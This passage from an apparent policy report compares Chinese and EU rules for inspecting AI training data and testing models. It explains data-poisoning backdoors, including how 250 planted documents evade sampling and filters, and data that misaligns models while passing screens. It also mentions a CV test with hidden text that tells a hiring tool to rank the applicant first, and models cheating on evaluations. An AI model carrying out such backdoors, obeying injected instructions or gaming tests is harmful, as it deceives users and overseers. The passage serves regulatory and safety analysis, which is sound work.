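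The copyright rules are vaguer. The company must not infringe other people's rights, must put someone in charge of copyright and must accept complaints. Assessors interview that person and put test questions to the service, but the standard does not require them to search the corpus for copyrighted works. The 2024 document was stricter here because it required companies to identify the main copyright risks before training and barred them from using infringing material.

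Before training, the company filters all the data with keywords, classifiers (models that sort content into categories) or spot checks by people. Assessors then take two large samples and check one with software and the other by hand. In both versions of the standard, 98% of the software-checked sample must pass, but only 96% of the hand-checked sample, so up to 160 of 4,000 items may be objectionable. The software threshold is presumably higher because keywords and classifiers miss problems that a person would notice. The 2025 standard requires a hand-checked sample for every type of data, so for a model trained on text, images, audio and video, assessors must now check 16,000 items by hand instead of 4,000.

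Labels are checked separately. The people who write them have to pass an assessment, and nobody may both label and review data in the same task. Reviewers check a sample from every batch of labels that teach a model to do a job. If they find mistakes, the company labels the batch again, and if they find prohibited content, it discards the batch. For labels that teach the model to behave safely, a reviewer has to approve every item.

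The standard also requires companies to check models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger. The 2024 document did not mention them. The addition is sensible, because checking a sample of 4,000 items by hand would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents in a large corpus. But the standard does not specify how to look for backdoors or how reliably a method must find them. Assessors only check that the company has a method and has kept records of using it.

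Two companion standards from the State Administration for Market Regulation took effect on the same day. *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), numbered GB/T 45652, covers the collection, preparation and use of training data. *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能数据标注安全规范* (2025), numbered GB/T 45674, covers data labelling, including software security and staff training.

### Testing answers and refusals

To test the model's answers, the company writes at least 2,000 questions. It needs 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 for each of the other 14, or 1,130 in total. It can choose the subjects of the rest. The questions must cover every language and type of content the service offers, and the company updates them at least monthly. Assessors put at least 1,000 questions to the model by hand and 1,000 through software.

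At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, so a model could give 100 objectionable answers in 1,000 and still pass. The threshold is stricter than it sounds because the test uses the model's original answers, before the company filters them.

A more serious weakness is that the company writes the questions used to assess its own model. The standard suggests that developers keep a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. It does not require these questions to differ from the ones in the formal assessment, so a company could train its model on the assessment questions. The officials' tests can correct for this only if their questions are new to the developer.

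The refusal tests check for both too few and too many refusals. The model has to refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that are plainly extreme or try to provoke prohibited content. It may refuse no more than 15 of another 300, which cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. A developer therefore can't pass by blocking every question about politics. A specialised model can skip irrelevant subjects, but it then has to refuse questions about them. The housing chatbot, for instance, might have to decline to discuss Chinese history.

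### What the final standard left out

The thresholds hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but their formal status did. The 2024 document presented both the sampling rules and the list of risks as binding. In the final standard, the list and most of the thresholds are in appendices marked "for reference". Only the 5% limit on sources and the 90% threshold for answers are in the main text. Regulators may still apply all of them, but a company now has more room to argue for another method.

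The final standard also drops several clauses. The 2024 document barred companies from training on information that China blocks online and required them to assess their chip supply. Under that document, companies that built on somebody else's model had to use one on file with the regulator. The document also required companies to suspend users who entered prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day, but companies now set that number themselves. The final standard adds rules for models that run on a user's device, which need a built-in content filter and regular updates.

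### What "quality" means under the list

Both versions contain the same five families of risk:

| Family | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, occupation, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets, unfair competition |
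| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, physical or mental harm |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers about medicine or finance |

Assessors count an item of training data as acceptable if it contains none of the prohibited content, so the resulting score is a poor guide to accuracy. A corpus of outdated housing rules could score 100%, and an assessor could count an accurate report about a protest as a defect if they decided that it harmed the national image. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents, concludes that the standards reflect the leadership's worries about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET's note on the draft data standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), observes that "safety"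 in that draft includes preventing physical harm and disinformation as well as censoring criticism of Party rule.

According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the April 2023 draft of the interim measures required training data to be "true and accurate". Baidu, Xiaomi and others objected, and the final text requires only effective measures to improve quality. The 2025 standard requires accurate labels and technical measures to reduce errors in answers, but it sets no pass mark for accuracy. It describes an accurate answer partly as one that agrees with "mainstream perception", which is a poor test when the mainstream is wrong or the government has shaped it.

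The standard contains even less about whether the data represent the people who will use the service. It requires companies to use several sources for each language and data type, and a "reasonable" mix of domestic and foreign data, but it sets no ratio. Neither rule would reveal that nearly all of the council's case files were about people with salaried jobs. Questions about occupational discrimination might catch a chatbot that insulted couriers, but probably not one that got their claims wrong. Political filtering can make a corpus less representative, because it removes one side of some arguments.

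The checks could still find other faults in the council's data. Assessors would ask whether residents had agreed to have their letters reused, and reviewers would sample the labels that marked claims as eligible.

### Evidence from practice

The number of generative AI services filed with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has grown quickly. It was 302 at the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications as of 31 October 2026. Companies completed about 37 filings a month in 2025 and more than 66 a month in September and October 2026. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot were on the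 list by March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

These figures suggest that the procedure hasn't closed the market, but they don't show how many companies gave up or how long the others waited. The government publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can adjust its model and try again, though some companies may spend a long time doing so. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models, of which about 45% had completed a filing. Academic institutions had built 60 of them and may never have planned to release them.

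The growth also raises doubts about how thoroughly officials can test. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models. There were 190 filed services that August, and there are now more than six times as many.

Scholars have disagreed about whether the filing amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices, and Matt Sheehan, who wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan's account of full filings, since a company gets its number only after passing two reviews. Zhang's description better fits the lighter registration. The American government denies that it licenses models, and a developer there can launch without a number.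 In China, a company has to display the model's name and its filing or registration number once a service is running.

Some enforcement happens through app stores. On 31 July 2023, a leading app store operator announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services without the required permits (解 and 赵, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, 2023). The operator cited earlier rules on synthetic media, and the interim measures took effect two weeks later. Criminal law also applies after release. In January 2026, a court heard the appeal in China's first case of an AI service provider sentenced over pornography (Merits & Tree, *人工智能月刊*, 2026). Neither case shows that regulators enforce the detailed rules on training data.

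CSET doubts that companies will follow those rules closely while they are rushing to develop new models. Companies may well neglect the consent rule, since full compliance would rule out much of the web. They could also easily change a corpus after checking it. After an important update, the standard requires only a new in-house assessment, so the public may be using a different model from the one officials tested. CSET also complains that China has often delayed publishing its standards. In December 2025, CSET had still not found a public copy of either companion standard, more than a month after both took effect.

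### The arguments for and against the scheme

The best argument for the Chinese scheme is that it applies to the products people use. AISI and CAISI concentrate on a few frontier models, whereas a Chinese company has to file even an ordinary chatbot with little hacking ability. The pass marks are public, unlike the American threshold, so a small developer can prepare for them. Officials can also hold back a service until the company fixes it, which AISI cannot do.

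The strongest objection is that the same power lets the government decide what a chatbot may say about it. Officials who can refuse a filing number because a model leaks medical records can also refuse one because it accurately describes a massacre. Outsiders could not tell which had happened, since the government publishes neither the test results nor the failures. A country that did not want to test for political risks could keep most of the procedure and use a different list of risks. It would still need to publish its reasons for each refusal and allow appeals, because officials could make political decisions even with a list limited to privacy and discrimination.

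The scheme also exempts systems that a company uses only internally, although these can do serious harm. The standard covers services that people reach through an app or a programming interface but has no specific rule on publishing a model's weights, which matters because China produces the best downloadable models. Bit Wise suggests that the burden may push companies to sell to businesses or launch abroad first, since the Chinese regulator does not test products in those markets.

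### Testing for frontier risks

The 2024 document told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. The final standard omits this passage. This removed little practical protection, because the passage required no test and set no threshold. But the standard has no equivalent of the cyber tests that AISI and CAISI ran on Kimi K3, so a Chinese model could pass all its checks and still be able to take over a company's network.

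*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report for the World Internet Conference led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, recommends going further. It calls for testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Developers would set capability thresholds in advance and keep the ability to take control of the system, restrict it or shut it down. The report's contributors included people from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Chinese research institutes, as well as from abroad, and at least seven of them had also helped to draft the 2025 standard.

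The report appeared in November 2026 and does not represent the position of any government. Adding its proposals to the existing filing procedure would be easier than creating a new procedure, since officials already get access to services before launch. The officials would need different skills, however, because a keyword list and a question bank are not enough to judge whether a model can break into a network.

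## Experiments on what inspection of training data can find

China's assessors judge a corpus of many millions of documents by reading a few thousand of them. This works well for some faults and hardly at all for others, depending mostly on how common the fault is and whether a reader would recognise it.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose an inspector draws 4,000 items at random from a large corpus and passes the corpus if no more than 80 of them (2%) are bad. The table shows the chance that the corpus passes for different shares of bad items in it.

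| Bad items in the corpus | Expected number in the sample | Chance that the corpus passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 60 | More than 99% |
| 2% | 80 | About 53% |
| 2.5% | 100 | About 2%, or one time in 47 |
| 250 in 100 million | 0.01 | Practically 100% |

The rule reliably distinguishes a corpus with 1.5% bad items from one with 2.5%. The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard allows 160 failures in a hand-checked sample, so a corpus with 4% bad items has about an even chance of passing that standard. A sample of 4,000 measures a fault rate of 2% to within about 0.4 percentage points, whether the corpus contains one million documents or 100 million.

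The last row of the table covers an attacker who has planted 250 documents among 100 million. The sample has about a 1% chance of containing at least one of them. Even if it did and the inspector recognised the document, the corpus would still pass, because the rule allows 80 failures.

Allowing no failures would barely help, since the poisoned corpus would still pass 99% of the time. If an inspector finds nothing wrong in 4,000 documents, they can conclude with the usual 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 4,000 are bad. A corpus of 100 million could therefore still contain up to about 75,000 bad documents. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents, the inspector would have to sample about 1.2 million. At one document a minute, reading them would take 20,000 hours, or about twelve years for one person working full-time.

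Software can scan the whole corpus, but it raises false alarms. If a filter catches all 250 planted documents and wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand, reviewers have to find those 250 among roughly 100,000 false alarms. The filter can catch all 250 only if its designers knew what to look for.

An inspector can do better by sampling some sources more heavily than others. If all 250 documents came from one forum that supplied 10,000 documents, a sample of 4,000 from that forum would contain about 100 of the 250. Good provenance records are therefore more useful for finding this kind of fault than a larger random sample, because they show which sources a stranger could have edited.

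### How few documents can poison a model

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025. The researchers trained models of four sizes, up to 13 billion parameters, from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents scattered at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, to check whether the amount of clean data mattered. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens, equivalent to 100 million documents of 2,600 tokens each.

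The planted documents were meant to create a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish when a particular phrase appears in its prompt and write normally otherwise. To test for it, the researchers gave each model 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the phrase, and measured how random the continuations were.

With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably on any model. With 250, it worked on all four model sizes, although those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. With 500, the backdoor also appeared at about the same stage of training in all four sizes.

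The researchers found the same pattern when they retrained finished chat models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The backdoor made the models comply with harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. Its success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger phrase, the models still refused harmful requests, and they did about as well as before on standard tests of ability.

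The experiments are weak evidence that somebody could compromise a finished commercial model with 250 web pages. Gibberish output is more a nuisance than a danger, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure during training. Anthropic points out that earlier work found it harder to plant more harmful behaviour, such as getting past a model's safeguards. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive the safety training developers do before release.

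Anthropic also argues that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to act first and the defender can then examine both the data and the model. It says attackers have more trouble getting documents into a developer's corpus than producing enough of them. But the defender's advantage depends on the developer keeping the corpus. If somebody discovers a trigger phrase a year after release, a developer with a stored copy can search all 100 million documents for the phrase and trace the source of those that contain it. A government that cannot expect inspectors to find planted documents in advance could at least require developers to keep their training data.

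### What a model loses when its developer removes data

Inspection is easier when a developer has removed a whole category of data, because inspectors know what should be missing and can search for it. It is harder to determine how much the removal achieves.

An early result for language models was encouraging. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic models. This reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and the models kept their useful abilities.

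AISI's October 2026 study addressed the same question for protein language models. These models learn from amino acid sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, by predicting hidden parts. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will change what a protein does. Developers usually publish the weights, and the worry is that someone could use such a model to help design a dangerous virus. For this reason, the developers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viral sequences out of the training data.

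Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on a public collection of proteins. Their filters ranged from the narrowest, which removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the entries), to the widest, which removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%). They compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size on three tasks. The table shows the effects of the wide filters.

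| Task | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing hidden amino acids | Worse at every size | Practically unchanged |
| Predicting the effects of mutations | Clearly worse at the two largest sizes | Practically unchanged |
| Predicting which distant parts of a protein touch | 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points worse at the three largest sizes | Up to 0.7 points better at some sizes |

Larger models lost more from filtering, because unfiltered models of the same size had learned more. The researchers measured how well a model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory results, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is perfect agreement. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered models improved by 0.196 on viral proteins and the filtered ones by only 0.071. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23. This is close to what a developer would want from a filter,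 since it limited improvement on viral proteins but not on others.

But the loss was uneven across viral families. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the measured decline on the guessing task, apparently because the unfiltered models had learned that family best. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions had worsened. An inspector who confirmed that a developer had removed every viral protein could still overestimate how much ability the model had lost, which only a test of the model could determine.

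Training the filtered models on the missing sequences restored almost all of their lost performance on the guessing and mutation tasks. The retrained models became slightly worse on other proteins, but this loss was far smaller than their gain on viral ones. Recovery was most expensive at the largest model size, where it took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

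Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single design, which is relatively poor at predicting viral proteins. They trained for less time than the design's developers did, which probably made the filters look weaker than they would be in practice. They also left out the cost of finding the removed sequences, although most are public. The tasks measure knowledge of viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, so nobody can infer from these scores how dangerous a model is.

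Filtering was ten times as hard to undo as later defences in language models, but it could still be cheap to undo if those defences cost almost nothing to remove. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that somebody who already had suitable data could reverse the filter on a language model with 6.9 billion parameters for about $50 of computing. That person might not need to retrain the model at all. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool.

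The value of a filter to a government therefore depends on how the model is released. If the developer keeps the weights and controls any retraining, outsiders cannot easily train the missing knowledge back into the model, though they may still be able to supply it in a prompt. If anyone can download the weights, evidence of careful filtering is a weak basis for predicting what the model will be able to do a week later.

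### Data that looks harmless

Several experiments in late 2026 showed that bad training data does not always look bad, so samples and filters can miss it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data to poisoned data can make the poison more effective.

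Even a stricter screen might miss training data that can misalign a model. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments in which training a model on false statements could misalign it. The researchers ran 400 items from each of their sets of false statements through two automated screens for harmful content. Neither screen flagged more than 2.25% of the sampled items from any set, and most sets had no flagged items.

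The researchers then trained a simple classifier to distinguish two versions of the data, only one of which caused misalignment. It was right 89% of the time on examples about facts covered in its training, but only about 60% of the time on examples about a new fact, where guessing would give 50%. It had learned the wording of particular examples, not a general way to tell which version was dangerous. A government's screen would have the same problem if its designers trained it only on the kinds of bad data they already knew.

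Researchers produced these effects under controlled conditions, often in small models, and developers do not rely on screening alone. Still, the finding by Clarke and colleagues poses a problem for any scheme that approves datasets one at a time. Suppose a supplier sells training examples with a certificate that a model trained on them behaved well. A developer who mixes them with other clean examples has made a new dataset, and the certificate may not hold for it. The Chinese rules require a check of each source and then a sample check of the combined corpus, but the second check covers the same visible faults as the first. To detect such effects, an inspector would have to train a model on the mixture and test it.

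### Should governments inspect the data first?

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026), a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that governments should "govern the data before the model", partly because data can override the safeguards in a finished model. In one experiment, researchers retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a narrow set of insecure computer code, and the model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Singhal adds that a threshold based on model size can miss such dangers, because a small model trained on sufficiently specific data may match a larger one. Singhal also argues that a flaw in the data reaches every copy of the model at once, and that developers can correct it much more cheaply before training than afterwards.

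Singhal proposes that governments decide in advance what data developers may collect and what they may use it for. Such rules are difficult to enforce because existing ones mostly rely on the developer's own account, so Singhal suggests several independent checks. Authorities can detect the training of a frontier model because it takes so much computing. Statistical tests can indicate whether a model learned from a particular dataset, and data owners can add hidden markers that later reveal unauthorised use. Singhal concedes that none of these checks proves that a developer complied, but an auditor could use them together. A national authority with licensing powers would handle any breach they revealed.

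The experiments support Singhal's diagnosis more than they support the proposed checks. Data can cause faults that tests of the finished model will miss, and a backdoor is the clearest example, but an inspector may not be able to find the fault in the data either. The statistical tests and hidden markers can help determine whether a developer used a particular collection, such as a publisher's archive or a set of medical records, but they can't help find 250 documents that nobody has identified.

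Monitoring computing power might reveal a company training a frontier model, but it would miss someone using one chip for 20 hours, which was enough to restore what AISI's filters had removed from the largest protein model. That person need not be a developer or have any contact with the regulator, so rules about developers' data would apply only after the harm, if at all.

Another of Singhal's proposals fits the evidence better. Developers would combine data sources gradually within a limited field, observe the result, and widen the field only as they came to understand the effects. They might then notice harmful interactions between datasets that looked harmless separately. The choice between inspecting data and testing models would also matter less, because developers would have to train and test a model to observe the result. Singhal accepts that results from small systems will not always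 hold for larger ones, and that safeguards in the model remain necessary.

The case for inspecting the data first is much stronger for ordinary faults, such as wrong labels, which are common enough to appear in a sample and plain enough for a competent reader to recognise. Suppose the council asks experienced caseworkers to decide 400 old housing claims again without seeing the original answers, and they disagree with 40 of those answers. About 10% of the labels in the whole collection are then doubtful, give or take 3 percentage points. The same sample would show how many files relied on rules that have since changed, and how many lacked a record that the council could lawfully reuse them.

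Sampling can also reveal that data are unrepresentative, provided the inspector has something to compare them with. If 15% of the city's claimants are self-employed but only 2% of the council's files are about self-employed people, a sample of 400 files will include about 8 such files instead of about 60, a difference far too large to be chance. To notice this, the inspector must think to record each claimant's type of work and have a reliable figure for the city, just as an inspector of medical scans would need to know which patients a hospital treats. At ten minutes a file, the check would take one person less than two weeks. It would reveal the gap that the chatbot's safety test missed, and the developer could collect more files before paying to train the model.

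## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It requires developers of "high-risk" systems to use data that represent the people the system is for. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so its developer must show that the tool and its data suit that purpose.

General-purpose models can be used for many tasks, so the Act has separate rules for them. Their developers must document each model and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of the most capable models must also assess whether those models could cause large-scale harm. These duties have applied since August 2025, but those for high-risk systems don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

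### Which systems are high-risk

Under the Act, a system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, or because of how it is used. The listed uses fall into eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

The July amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarify the rule for products. AI has a safety function if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, but functions that serve only convenience or efficiency don't count. Stopping a lift door from closing on somebody would be a safety function, unlike merely shortening the wait. AI in machinery now comes mainly under that sector's own law, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

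The list of essential services includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. The council's chatbot would probably be high-risk if it assessed the courier's claim. If it only explained the rules to residents, the developer could argue that it was not high-risk, although a wrong explanation could cost a family just as much money.

### Risk, data and accuracy

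Article 9 of the Act requires developers to manage risks throughout the life of a high-risk system. They must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them, where possible by changing the design. They must also add safeguards against the risks that remain, and give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. Any risk left after these measures must be "acceptable", a term the article does not define.

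Developers must also test the system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have set in advance. They can't choose a pass mark after seeing the results, but they can still set an easy one if they can defend it as appropriate to the system's purpose.

Article 10, on data quality, requires training and testing data to be relevant to the system's purpose and sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for. As far as possible, the data must also be complete and free of errors. Recital 67, in the Act's preamble, applies these standards to labels too. The developer must be able to explain where the data came from, what they are supposed to measure, and what is missing. It must also look for and correct biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination. The data must also suit the place where the system is used, so one city's case files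 may be unsuitable for a city with different housing rules.

Article 10 requires representative data but sets no sample size, pass mark or method. A dataset that leaves out most couriers would clearly fail this requirement, but a developer and an inspector could disagree about how many couriers would be enough. China's standard does set sample sizes and pass marks, but mostly for prohibited content.

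Article 15 requires a system to be appropriately accurate, perform consistently, and resist errors and attacks. The system's instructions must state its level of accuracy. Developers must take measures against data poisoning where appropriate, but they do not have to prove that their data are clean. The experiments with 250 planted documents suggest that nobody could prove this by sampling.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies

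A conformity assessment is the procedure by which a developer shows that a product meets these requirements before selling it. Sometimes a notified body, an organisation that a European state authorises to carry out such assessments, has to take part. The 2026 law amended parts of Article 43, which originally divided the work as follows:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the developer fully applies the official technical standards | The developer alone or a notified body, as the developer chooses |
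| Biometrics, if those standards are missing or the developer applies only part of them | A notified body |
| The other seven fields | The developer alone |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body |

Where the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

Under Annex VII, the notified body examines how the developer manages quality and checks whether the technical documentation shows that the system complies. It can ask for the training and test data and carry out its own tests. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the developer has to retrain the system before applying again. A notified body that approves a faulty system may face legal claims, depending on national law.

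A developer who substantially modifies a system has to repeat the assessment. Systems that continue to learn after release are an exception if the developer planned and documented the changes in the original assessment.

### A hiring tool from data audit to declaration

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks applications for warehouse jobs. Employment is one of the eight fields, so the company itself would assess the tool. It would start by writing down the tool's purpose, which is to help recruiters decide which applications to read first. The main risk is that the tool ranks qualified people too low. A foreseeable misuse is that recruiters reject the bottom half of applications without reading them.

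The company trained the tool on 60,000 old applications, each labelled with whether the employer invited the applicant to an interview. In its data audit, the company finds that 3% of these applicants had taken a career break of more than a year, compared with 12% of current applicants. The labels are a bigger problem, because a tool that perfectly predicted managers' past decisions would copy any prejudice the managers had against people who had stayed at home with children. More applications labelled the same way would not correct this. The company therefore hides the career dates in a large sample of applications and asks experienced recruiters to grade them again.

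Before testing, the company decides that the tool must shortlist qualified applicants with and without a career break at rates no more than five percentage points apart. The test set has 1,700 qualified applicants without a break and 300 with one. The tool shortlists 80% of those without a break and 60% of those with one, so it fails.

After the company retrains the tool on the new labels, the rates are 79% and 77%. This two-point gap isn't enough to show that the tool passes, because with only 300 people in the smaller group, the margin of error is about five points either way, and the true gap could be as large as seven. To be reasonably sure that the gap was below five points, the company would need about 1,500 qualified applicants with a career break in its test set. A good threshold would therefore include both the largest acceptable gap and how certain the company must be that the tool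 meets it, but the Act doesn't set either.

To compare applicants by ethnicity or disability, the company needs data that European privacy law normally bars it from processing. The Act makes an exception when processing the data is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists an extension of this exception among the main changes in July. It now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI.

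The company then tests how well the tool handles unusual layouts and CVs that contain hidden text instructing it to rank the applicant first. The checklist *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists reports of such robustness tests as evidence of compliance. Recruiters will mostly read the applications that the tool has ranked highly, so if the tool will learn from their choices, the company also has to prevent a feedback loop.

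In the self-assessment set out in Annex VI, the company verifies its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the tool as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark (the European sign that a product complies) and registers the tool in an EU database. It can now sell the tool, even if nobody outside the company has looked at the applications or asked why it chose five percentage points. Authorities can demand the documents later.

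### Late standards and new dates

Technical standards are supposed to specify how companies can meet requirements such as "sufficiently representative" data. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through a joint committee. If the European Commission, the EU's executive, formally recognises a standard, it is called a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

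The committee's standard on quality management, EN 18286, took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It would help the hiring company organise its work but would not specify how many applicants to test. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists the standards on dataset quality, bias, risk management and cybersecurity as in development in July 2026. According to DIN, the German standards institute, work on the dataset standard began in September 2024, and the standard will define measures of representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, and methods for assessing them.

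The standards bodies have tried to speed up. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they will skip the final formal vote on a standard if national members approve the draft at the earlier consultation stage, which they call an exceptional and temporary measure. Any comments from that consultation will then have to wait for the next version, so a company could follow a standard with faults that experts have already pointed out and still benefit from the legal presumption.

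The EU postponed the high-risk rules because, according to the amending law, late standards and slow preparation by national governments had made compliance more of a burden than expected. The rules for the eight fields now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association.

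A narrower rule on safeguards has applied since 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The Act's new prohibitions cover systems that generate sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A developer may not release a system made for this purpose. It also may not release a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatably produces such images, unless the generator has adequate safeguards. The amending law mentions cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse as possible safeguards. Under that law, the ban doesn't prevent testers who have a legal right to do so from trying to generate illegal images to check the safeguards.

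### The rules for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. They must also publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

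The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. The developer names large public datasets, describes other sources, such as licensed collections and conversations with users, and explains how it removed illegal content. For data from the web, it lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took from them. Smaller companies can list fewer. The developer only has to give the amount of text as a broad range, and one of the ranges runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold difference.

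Such a summary can show a newspaper that its website was a major source, or that a model was trained mostly on English text, but not whether the labels were right or whether an attacker had planted documents. If the 250 poisoned documents came from small websites, those sites might not be on the list.

Developers of the most capable models have further duties because of "systemic risk", the possibility of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can also designate models below this threshold. Developers must test the model, including by attacking it, then assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and other attacks. The risks the Commission mentions are chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber attacks, manipulation, loss of control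 and threats to fundamental rights.

### The Code of Practice and the model report

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a developer who doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act by other means. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused.

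Under the safety chapter, a developer of a model with systemic risk writes a model report before release. The report describes the model, the tests and their results, and explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable. It must also describe what would invalidate that explanation, such as a new way around the safeguards. The developer must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

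The developer sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time it releases the model. If the developer sends a shorter version by then, it can take up to 15 more working days to send the full report, so the Office may see the full report only after the public has begun using the model. The Office does not have to approve the report, and the developer decides whether to release the model. If the developer misjudged a risk, the model could be on sale for weeks before the Office noticed.

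### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal or recall. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

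A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office and can alert it to dangerous models. The Office has also opened a confidential channel through which people who work with AI developers can report violations.

The EU now has legal powers that AISI lacks, although AISI has much more published experience of testing frontier models itself. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Office has the legal means to act against dangerous models but needs more political backing, money and expertise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Without enough expertise, the Office may fail to recognise a poor test or a model that is cheating, which would make its power to test models much less useful.

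### Agents that left their test environments

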